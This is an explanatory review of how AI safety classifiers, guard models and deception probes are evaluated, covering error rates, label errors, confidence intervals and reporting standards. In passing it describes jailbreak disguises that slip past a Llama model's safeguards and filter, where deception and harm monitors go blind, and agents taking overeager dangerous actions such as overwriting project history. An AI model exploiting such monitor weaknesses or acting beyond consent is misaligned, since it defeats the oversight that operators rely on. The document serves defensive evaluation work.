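Feng and colleagues report that average TPR rose from 39% to 45%, but this average includes the unsafe conversations that resemble the training data. For the seven new kinds of unsafe conversation alone, average TPR rose from 31% to 39%.

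An operator can't see from either average that the guard model misses almost all of three kinds of failure. A pooled TPR also depends on how many examples of each kind the test contains. If 90% of the unsafe examples were controlling replies and 10% were insecure code, the guard model alone would have a TPR of 74%, even though it caught none of the insecure code. Reporting the TPR for each kind of failure keeps the pooled figure from hiding these misses.

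The novelty detectors also raised many false alarms on unfamiliar safe conversations. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both detectors it flagged 97.8%. The 1% false positive rate applied only to familiar safe conversations.

False alarms of this kind are easy to reduce once a developer knows about them. With only the activation-based detector added, the guard model flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations. Giving that detector 20 harmless Swahili examples cut the share to 7.6% without lowering the average TPR. But developers can't do this in advance for every kind of harmless conversation that is new to the classifier.

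Training on more kinds of failure helped only in some cases. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. To check whether variety itself helped, they compared each result with what separate guard models caught between them when each was trained with only one of the six added. Training on all six together worked much better when the seventh kind was hidden tool use or scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

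An average AUROC can hide weak categories too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a deception probe on ten datasets, using the default training instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). Its AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The probe did best on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, and worst on a dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they know, where it usually scored honest answers higher than lies.

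The researchers then trained probes for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe across all ten datasets. The 0.797 is inflated because the researchers chose each probe on the same data they used to evaluate it. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time.

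Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match. They tested this on artificial examples, knowing in advance which kind of deception each contained. The matching probe beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the three best for only eight. Specialised probes therefore help with known threats, but there is no assurance that they will detect kinds of deception nobody has anticipated.

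### Whether the labels capture the behaviour of concern

A lie is easy to label when a researcher has instructed the model to tell it. Operators worry more about models that deceive people without being asked, and those cases are much harder to label because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. Telling them apart requires evidence about what the model believed and was trying to do.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that there currently aren't enough examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest to evaluate detectors of strategic deception. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

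A high AUROC on instructed lies may mean only that a probe detects the instruction's effect on the model. Natarajan and colleagues train their probes on factual statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The labels show which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. They also exclude the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

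In one of their examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions encouraged it to protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. It answered a question about aircraft safety truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about outright lies classified it correctly. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so a test for deception should include fiction and role-play among its safe examples.

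Another common problem is proxy labels, which record something easier to measure than the behaviour of concern. Jailbreak filters often use a prompt's harmfulness as a proxy for whether it will get a harmful answer. To check whether one implies the other, Luo and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on a Llama model, both in plain form and in a disguised form meant to get past its safeguards.

Disguising the requests raised the share that succeeded from 5% to 27%. An internal harmfulness score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well, though the disguises lowered its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803. But among the disguised requests, it ranked a successful one above a failed one only 22% of the time.

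When used as a filter, with a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate at 5%, the score blocked 31 of the 73 requests that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. One likely reason is that the model refuses requests it represents internally as harmful, so the requests that succeed tend to have low scores.

The filter still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful requests as random blocking would have for the same number of false alarms. A classifier trained to predict success from the same internal features had an AUROC of 0.930, so those features contained the information needed to predict success. The main test had only 27 successes, but the reversed ranking also appeared with other models and with a second judge of whether an answer was harmful.

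Xiao (2026) proves in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that, without further assumptions, a classifier with a perfect AUROC on proxy labels can have any AUROC from 0 to 1 on the behaviour of concern. To learn how well a proxy works, developers need some examples labelled for both the proxy and the behaviour.

### Errors in the labels

Even when the labels are meant to capture the right behaviour, some will be wrong, and a few mistakes can dominate a low false-positive rate. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test examples labelled safe are really unsafe, and the classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the truly safe ones. Its measured false-positive rate would be about 0.55% instead of 0.1%, because about 45 of the 55 flagged examples are mislabelled.

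| | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really safe | 9,950 | about 10 |
| Unsafe but labelled safe | 50 | 45 |
| All labelled safe | 10,000 | about 55 |

The measured FPR is 0.55%, more than five times the true rate. About 45 of the 55 apparent false alarms are correct flags. A better classifier that caught all 50 mislabelled examples would have a higher measured FPR.

The effect is worse when a developer uses these labels to set the threshold. To get a measured FPR of 0.1%, the threshold can flag only ten of the 10,000 examples. If the 50 mislabelled examples score like other unsafe ones, the classifier can flag no more than about a fifth of them, and its TPR on unsafe examples in general can't exceed about 20%. In general:

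TPR at a measured FPR ≤ measured FPR / share of safe labels that are wrong

This limit applies even to a classifier that ranks every truly unsafe example above every truly safe one. The label errors would hardly lower its AUROC, which would still be about 0.998. Harmless examples labelled unsafe limit the measured TPR. If they make up 5% of the examples labelled unsafe, a classifier that makes no errors will appear to miss 5% of unsafe examples.

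Developers can find many of these mistakes by having people review the safe-labelled examples that score highest. In this case, that would reveal 45 of the 50. The other five would still count as correct decisions even though they are misses, so reviewers should also check a sample of the unflagged examples.

Hard negatives are especially prone to labelling errors because they lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. For example, one JailbreakBench prompt that Nikolenko and colleagues used as a safe example asks for an email that gets a user to give their login details. Many people would call that a request for help with phishing.

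Language models label some test sets, and their mistakes can be hard to notice. To check the labels in *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge all 900 requests without seeing the original labels, and its judgments matched 94.2% of those labels. Removing the pairs it disputed changed the AUROCs on the matched pairs by no more than about 0.02, so doubtful labels don't explain the sharp fall in performance. But 94.2% agreement would be far too low for measuring an FPR of 0.1%.

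Errors that the classifier and the judge share are more misleading, because the evaluation counts them as correct. Pavlou and colleagues describe a related problem in medicine called incorporation bias, which arises when doctors evaluate a test against a diagnosis they made using that test's result. A developer who uses the same language model for both the classifier and the judge risks a similar bias. Labels from people or an unrelated model help, though they may still share some of the classifier's mistakes.

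Dropping every example on which the judges disagree produces cleaner labels, but it also removes the cases most likely to cause errors. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of 9,500 clearly safe examples and 10% of 500 borderline examples that are also safe. Its FPR is about 0.6%. Dropping the borderline examples lowers the measured rate to 0.1%, even though the classifier will still have to score such examples in use.

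Medical researchers face a similar choice when a scan is unreadable. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of heart-scan studies in which the AUROC was 0.93 when researchers counted unreadable results as errors, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled them in other ways, such as leaving them out. Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting unclear results as a separate group. In a safety benchmark, the correct label may be unclear rather than the test result, but developers of safety classifiers can still report examples with disputed labels separately, stating how many there are and what share the classifier flags.

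## How many examples an error rate needs

A classifier with a true false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.5% has about an 8% chance of flagging none of 500 safe prompts, which would give it a measured FPR of 0%. At a true FPR of 0.1%, 500 prompts produce half a false flag on average, so a test of this size gives little evidence about whether the rate is 0.1% or several times higher.

### No errors in n examples

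If a classifier flags none of n independent safe examples, we can calculate the highest plausible value of its true FPR, p.

1. A single safe example escapes a flag with probability 1 − p, so all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

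Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. For a safety classifier, 500 safe examples without a false flag support only the claim that the FPR is below 0.6%. A developer needs about 3,000 such examples to support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

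A test of 3,000 examples is enough only if it produces no false flags. Each false flag raises the number of examples needed to support the same claim.

| False flags in the test | Safe examples needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Even a classifier with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of producing no false flags on 3,000 safe examples. A developer who expects a rate that close to the limit should plan for a much larger test.

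### Intervals when there are some errors

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval works for any number of errors. The upper end of a 95% interval is the error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer. The lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

In the matched-request study, Schwarz also ran six classifiers on a separate set of 479 harmless requests, and each flagged one. That is a measured FPR of 0.2%, but the exact interval runs from 0.005% to 1.2%. In a million harmless requests, each classifier could raise from about 50 to 12,000 false alarms. Pooling the six results as 6 false flags in 2,874 would make the estimate look more precise than it is, because all six classifiers flagged the same request.

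The exact interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. So with no errors in n examples, the exact interval's upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Schwarz gives an upper limit of 1.5% for a probe that flagged none of 250 safe prompts, where the rule of three would give 1.2%.

True-positive rates have the same problem, and they are often estimated from fewer examples. Suppose a classifier catches 48 of 50 unsafe examples, a TPR of 96%. If the true TPR were 86.3%, the chance of catching 48 or more would be 2.5%. If it were 99.5%, the chance of catching 48 or fewer would be 2.5%. The exact 95% confidence interval is therefore 86.3% to 99.5%, so the miss rate could be from 0.5% to 13.7%.

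Many researchers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). For 48 out of 50, it runs from 90.6% to an impossible 101.4%. When there are no errors, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 examples and found that these 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

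Those simulations covered true rates from 0 to 1, and the problem is worse for rare errors. With a true FPR of 1%, 37% of tests with 100 safe examples have no false flags, and the normal interval then excludes the true value. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, since the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For 48 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 86.5% to 98.9%, so using it instead of the exact interval makes little difference here.

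*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. That advice suits accuracy figures, but a test with thousands of safe examples can still be too small for the approximation when the false positive rate (FPR) is low. At an FPR of 0.1%, 3,000 safe examples give only three false flags on average.

### Why separation figures look more precise

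Schwarz's probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.998 (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000) on the 250 safe and 320 harmful prompts. The same safe prompts were only enough to show that its FPR was below 1.5%. Every example contributes to AUROC, but only the highest-scoring safe examples determine which thresholds give a low FPR.

In the equal-variance normal model, a classifier with a Cohen's d of 3 has a true AUROC of 0.983. A test on 250 safe and 250 unsafe examples will usually measure that AUROC to within 0.01, but it measures error rates much less precisely. If the developer sets the threshold just above the third-highest safe score, the classifier flags two of the 250 safe examples, or 0.8%. In 95% of such tests, the true FPR at that threshold will be between 0.25% and 2.9%, and the true TPR between 57% and 86%.

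A separation ratio can similarly look precise when the sample has missed rare, high-scoring safe examples. If each class has a standard deviation half as large as its mean, 250 examples of each kind determine a ratio of 27 to within about 9%. But if 1 safe example in 500 scores close to 1, a sample of 250 safe examples has a 61% chance of containing none of these, and neither the ratio nor its interval would then reflect them.

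Some tests are too small to measure a low FPR. One deception test in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) has 27 honest examples, so the lowest nonzero FPR it can measure is 1/27, or about 3.7%. The paper's main measure of detection is AUROC, reported with a confidence interval.

### Examples that resemble each other

All of these calculations assume independent examples. Suppose that a developer writes 50 safe prompts and has a language model paraphrase them until there are 10 versions of each. If the classifier handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so the 500 prompts carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. For groups of equal size m, the usual correction is:

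effective number of examples = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between errors on two examples from the same group. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the classifier always flags all of a group or none of it.

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of examples | Upper bound on FPR after no false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.3% |
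| 1 | 50 | 6% |

A test with no false flags gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count the 50 groups rather than the individual prompts. The 6% bound then holds for any correlation, because the share of prompts flagged can't exceed the share of groups with at least one flag.

When a test does have errors, the developer can estimate the effect of grouping from the data. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term to the ordinary one:

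clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × (sum of products of deviations for pairs in the same group)

A deviation is an example's result minus the average result. If results in the same group tend to deviate in the same direction, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied this calculation to language models answering benchmark questions. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88.

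Attack prompts often share a template as well. In one family that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, the 500 prompts contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the text appended to it, so the team built a second set with 850 different requests in the same kind of template. On Llama-2, the MTK classifier caught 11.2% of the second set and 11.4% of the original family. The catch rate therefore didn't depend on the one request, but both sets test only one method of attack.

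Researchers often use the bootstrap to get an interval for a figure such as AUROC. They draw examples from the test set at random, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, and recalculate the figure. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With grouped data, they should draw whole groups and keep every example in each. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing language models, describes a function that does this. Schwarz drew matched pairs, and *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), a study of heart recordings, drew participants instead of heartbeats.

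Gao resampled whole medical specialties to compare two monitors for high-stakes requests. At thresholds meant to keep the FPR at or below 10%, adding a probe to a text-based monitor raised the TPR by 7.6 percentage points, but the interval ran from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 22.1. Resampling by group does not make up for having very few groups. It also can't give a useful upper bound on the FPR when the test has no false flags, because every resample will have none either.

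Groups also need to stay together when a developer divides data into training and test sets. Luo and colleagues divided their source prompts before creating paraphrases, translations and encoded versions, so no test prompt was a variant of a training prompt. Dividing data by recording may not be enough. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained probes to detect when a model controlling a simulated robot was about to fail. The training and test runs were separate but started from identical states, so Mahato and Ren don't present the results as evidence about new situations.

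### Per turn or per transcript

A classifier that monitors a conversation or an agent may score every turn. If its FPR is 0.1% per turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a safe transcript of 100 turns is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

Errors within a transcript are rarely independent. A transcript about malware analysis may trigger false flags on many turns, while one about cooking triggers none. For transcripts of equal length, the exact relationship is:

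FPR per transcript = turns × FPR per turn / average false flags in a transcript that has any

| Average false flags in a flagged transcript | FPR per transcript |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.05 (independent errors) | 9.5% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

The same per-turn rate is therefore consistent with any per-transcript rate from 0.1% to 10%. The per-transcript rate is close to its highest when false flags are independent across turns, and it falls as they cluster in fewer transcripts. Gao proves these limits in general and concludes that more data on single turns can't determine the per-transcript rate.

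Counting transcripts instead of turns avoids the problem of correlation between turns. If 300 independent safe transcripts produce no flags, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the false positive rate per transcript.

In Mahato and Ren's robot study, a low warning rate per step still meant frequent warnings. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. On runs with unaltered camera images, its warnings were active for 2.63% of steps, but it averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images in the main experiment.

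The TPR also depends on the unit, because a classifier that checks 100 turns has 100 chances to catch an unsafe transcript. Giving the TPR per transcript and the FPR per turn makes both rates look better. The figures for Zhang and colleagues' deception probes use these mixed units. Reports should name the unit for each rate and give the typical number of turns per transcript.

### Choosing the best of many variants

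Developers usually try many versions of a classifier before they report one. Suppose a probe has a true TPR of 80% at each of a model's 32 layers, and the developer tests every layer on the same 50 unsafe examples. If the layers made independent errors, the best one would have a measured TPR of about 91% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real layers make similar errors, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it. Picking the best of many prompts, random seeds or ways of combining token scores causes the same problem.

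The standard remedy is to use different data for each choice. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a probe to detect violations of regulations and company policies. They used 40% of their data to fit the probe, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to choose the threshold and the last 20% for one final test. Splitting the data this way makes the test set smaller. In one of their 20 subject areas, it had only 16 pairs of examples, and even with no false positives on 16 safe examples, the upper bound on the FPR is 17%.

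Sadhu and colleagues also put random directions in the model's activations through the same search. These reached an average AUROC of 0.71, so 0.5 would have been too low a baseline for judging their probe's 0.95. Luck may not explain all of the 0.71, because a random direction can pick up part of a real difference between the classes. The comparison mattered more in a harder test on legal questions from a source the probe had not seen, where the probe's AUROC of 0.549 was above 0.5 but slightly below the 0.555 for random directions.

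Setting the standard for success in advance limits another kind of selection. Sadhu and colleagues decided beforehand that their probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 subject areas. It did so in 11, and they reported the failure. They had earlier counted 13, partly because a programming error left out one baseline.

Developers with too little data for a separate selection set can report the result for every variant. Mahato and Ren had no record of why they had chosen the three layers they tested, so they gave the AUROC for each: 0.952, 0.801 and 0.972. Reporting only the best figure would have hidden how much the result depends on the layer.

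Detection rates can also vary widely between seeds. MTK's released seed for Mistral, the best of about 50 by AUROC, caught every prompt in the attack family described above, but the median across 50 seeds was 30.3%. A developer who expects others to rebuild the classifier with new seeds should report the median and the range. A developer who plans to deploy a particular seed can choose the best one, but should then measure its error rates on examples not used to choose it.

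## How classifiers that flag model behaviour are evaluated

Developers and researchers report safety classifiers' performance in several formats, which makes their results hard to compare. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, notes that there is "no common standard" for evaluating guard models. Practice is nonetheless converging, mainly in research on probes, where many papers now set thresholds on separate data and report the TPR at a low FPR. In content moderation, according to Hu, most evaluations still report overall accuracy on individual benchmarks.

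### F1, recall and combined scores

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models classify text under a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI's report *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the larger model an F1 of 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat. It doesn't report a TPR, an FPR or confidence intervals. About 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, and at that prevalence very different combinations of TPR and FPR can produce an F1 of 79.3%.

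| TPR | Precision | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 3.4% |
| 68% | 95% | 0.3% |

The first misses 1 in 20 toxic prompts and the second about 1 in 3, but the first raises about 13 times as many false alarms. F1 alone is not enough to tell which is closer to the real model.

OpenAI also reports 46.3% accuracy on an internal test that counts an answer as correct only if the model gives the right verdict under every policy in the prompt. The report doesn't give the number of policies. If errors under different policies were independent, 46.3% would mean a per-policy accuracy of about 86% with five policies and 93% with ten.

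*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) ranks 14 guard models by their TPR on 79,331 texts, on the grounds that misses are more dangerous than false alarms. A classifier that flagged everything would come first in this ranking. The paper doesn't report FPRs, but readers can calculate them from the TPR, the precision and the size of each class.

| Guard model | Rank | TPR | Precision | Implied FPR |
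|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 1 | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 2 | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| Granite Guardian | 5 | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 11 | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 13 | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Qwen Guard, the top-ranked model, flagged nearly half of the safe texts. Harsh and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers the model's TPR to 46.8% and its implied FPR to 7%. This allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, the last model in the table, which has the same FPR. Qwen Guard still catches nearly twice as many unsafe texts, but its lead is much smaller than in the ranking.

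The labels affect these results as much as the models do. Most of the texts come from a dataset with automated toxicity scores, and Harsh and colleagues labelled a text unsafe if its score was above 0.5. Changing the cut-off didn't change Qwen Guard's verdicts, but its implied FPR was 25% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 59% at 0.7. A higher cut-off relabels mildly toxic texts as safe, which turns many correct flags into false alarms.

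The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has an F1 of 38.0% on this benchmark and 82.9% on the moderation dataset in OpenAI's report. The two tests used different texts and labels, and the model's classifications also depend on the policy it is given, so an F1 score reflects the model, the policy and the test set together.

Some leaderboards publish the two error rates separately. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, does so and then combines them for each dataset:

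dataset score = 2 × (1 − FPR) × TPR / (1 − FPR + TPR)

This score weights the two kinds of error equally. A classifier that misses 30% of unsafe examples and flags 1% of safe ones scores 0.82, and so does one that misses 1% of unsafe examples and flags 30% of safe ones. In a million transcripts of which 1,000 are unsafe, the first would raise about 10,000 false alarms and the second about 300,000. HiveTrace also warns that it publishes no intervals or sample sizes, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis leads with an average F1 but also plots TPR against the share of safe content allowed, so readers can see which kind of error each model makes.

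A developer can instead weight errors by how much they matter. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on hard negatives. Their selected Gemini probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. That figure combines false alarm rates ranging from 0.7% on short ordinary prompts to 11.5% on long exchanges about legitimate security work, and miss rates ranging from 2.4% to 42.5% on different sets of attacks. The researchers published every component, so an operator with other priorities can apply other weights.

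### Evaluations of agents' actions

Guard models built to detect harmful content do poorly on agent transcripts. On three transcript benchmarks, *StepGuard* reports an average accuracy of 54.7% and an average F1 of 19.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model. If about half of the transcripts were unsafe, the model caught only about one in ten of them. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, had an average accuracy of 83.0% and an average F1 of 84.4%. *StepGuard* also runs guard models alongside working agents and measures how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agents still complete. Task completion reflects whether false alarms stop the agents from finishing their work, which a static test does not measure.

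*OSGuard* (2026) tests whether models can classify single actions by computer-operating agents as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with an accuracy of 79.9% and a macro-F1 of 0.80, both reported with 95% intervals. The breakdown by source is more informative than these overall scores because it shows that Gemini made no errors on ordinary actions from an existing benchmark, but no model had a macro-F1 above 0.48 on tasks with added safety constraints.

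A classifier can be accurate without applying the stated rule. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from compliance cases, shuffled it or replaced it with another, accuracy stayed the same for every guard model and probe they tested. Some of these guard models never receive the rule, so they couldn't have used it. But one that does receive it identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, and its verdicts still barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. Step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem. A good result under one policy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would follow a different policy.

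The same study shows how much a default threshold can distort F1. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 on the compliance cases but an F1 of only 0.158 at its default threshold. Resetting the threshold with a few labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that scores every token as an agent works. They divided transcripts into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled each chunk separately. They then set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe validation transcripts and used them in all later tests.

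| Safe examples | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Transcripts from the main test set | 5.44% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Legitimate cybersecurity requests | 5.73% |

An operator whose users mostly write ordinary code could expect far fewer false alarms than the nominal 5%. One of the comparison classifiers flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, though Alfano and colleagues note that its true flag rate could still be as high as 0.12%.

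On the main test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Its false positive rate of 5.44% is measured over whole transcripts, so the two figures don't form a single operating point. A language model labelled the chunks by working through a series of policy questions. Alfano and colleagues excluded any chunk for which it reached conflicting answers, so the test leaves out some difficult material.

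### Figures from classifiers in use

Developers sometimes publish how often a deployed classifier intervenes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. A refusal rate includes correct refusals, but when unsafe requests are rare it still puts a useful limit on the FPR:

FPR ≤ refusal rate / (1 − prevalence)

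The false positive rate on that traffic therefore can't be much above 0.05%. The refusal rate doesn't measure misses, since a classifier that never refused anything would have a refusal rate of zero and miss everything it should catch.

Anthropic has published error rates and sample sizes for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, but no confidence intervals. The Wilson intervals below assume that the examples are independent.

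| Test | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The two intervals for misses don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The real actions were probably harder to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

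Harder scenarios can produce far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage an action could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). Of these 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check, including file edits inside the user's project. Among the other 160, the miss rate was 70% and the FPR was 32%. Evaluators should therefore specify whether their error rates describe the classifier or the whole system.

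Anthropic also compared auto mode with human reviewers. Paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The announcement doesn't include an FPR for this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100%. Other figures suggest that auto mode wouldn't raise more false alarms than human reviewers. Users reject about 3% of ordinary permission prompts, while auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test. But these rates come from different people and commands, so a direct comparison would need the share of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode each rejected in the same sessions.

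The same announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". A denial rate can't show that, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms. If the classifier checked 26 independent, harmless actions in each session, a false positive rate of 0.4% alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions.

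### A minimum report, with help from medicine

Medical researchers have formal guidelines for studies of diagnostic tests. STARD 2015 is a checklist of 30 items that authors should report. QUADAS-2 helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results and whether the results apply to the patients they are interested in. Most of this guidance also applies to safety classifiers, because they and diagnostic tests both turn a measurement into a yes or no at some threshold. The left column of this table lists the minimum to report for a safety classifier.

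| What to report | Closest item in STARD or QUADAS-2 |
|---|---|
| What counts as one example, what makes it unsafe, and who labelled it | Definition of the reference standard, and whether those who applied it knew the test result |
| Where the safe and unsafe examples came from | Eligibility and recruitment; whether the study avoided a case-control design |
| The rule for choosing the threshold, and the data used | Cut-offs, and whether researchers set them in advance |
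| TPR and FPR, with counts and intervals | Table of test results against true condition; estimates with 95% intervals |
| Results for each kind of unsafe behaviour and for hard negatives | Severity of disease in patients, and alternative diagnoses in people without it |
| Expected true and false flags per day at the prevalence in use | Intended use and role of the test |
| The TPR of a simple baseline at the same FPR | None |
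| Error rates after each change to the model or classifier | None |

Under STARD, researchers should also report how they handled unclear results. For guard models, these include outputs that aren't valid verdicts. Harsh and colleagues excluded such outputs, but an operator has to either block the text or let it through. A report should give the number of invalid outputs and count each one according to how the deployed system would handle it.

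The guidelines lack the last two items partly because doctors can usually expect a blood test to behave the same way next month. Shire and Kim found that an update to an AI model, by contrast, can multiply the FPR of the probe that reads it. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for medical AI, adds items on datasets and fairness between groups of patients.

Publishing the score, label and source of every test example would let readers calculate most of the table themselves. Hu released each tested model's verdict and confidence score for every item, so other researchers can apply a different threshold without rerunning the models.

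### Baselines at the same false-positive rate

A comparison with a simple baseline, such as word counts, must hold the FPR equal because any classifier catches more by flagging more. It takes three steps:

1. Run the baseline and count the safe examples it flags.
2. Set the classifier's threshold so that it flags the same number of safe examples.
3. Compare the shares of unsafe examples that the two methods catch.

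Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used the model's own refusals as a baseline in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. This baseline is especially relevant because a detector that reads a model's activations is most valuable when it catches harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer.

The study covered 15 models. On familiar prompts, every internal detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but a classifier based on word counts also reached 0.96 to 0.98. The study therefore used prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests framed respectably and harmless ones containing alarming words. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts that each method caught when its false-alarm rate was set to match the model's own.

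| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Word counts | 24% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Text embeddings with a linear classifier | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading the last position before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. With activations taken at the end of the request, it did worse than counting the model's refusals. The word-count and embedding classifiers had more training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same examples raised its share only to 24%.

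The score read from activations just before the reply mostly followed whether the model was going to refuse. Models often differ in which prompts they refuse, and each model's score tended to match its own refusals. Reading at this position looks much better, with a median gain over refusals within each model of 7.4 percentage points, but a detector like this can't catch a request that the model has no tendency to refuse.

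Part of the gain also came from an undercounted baseline. Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for standard phrases. They audited 135 replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful prompts, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently.

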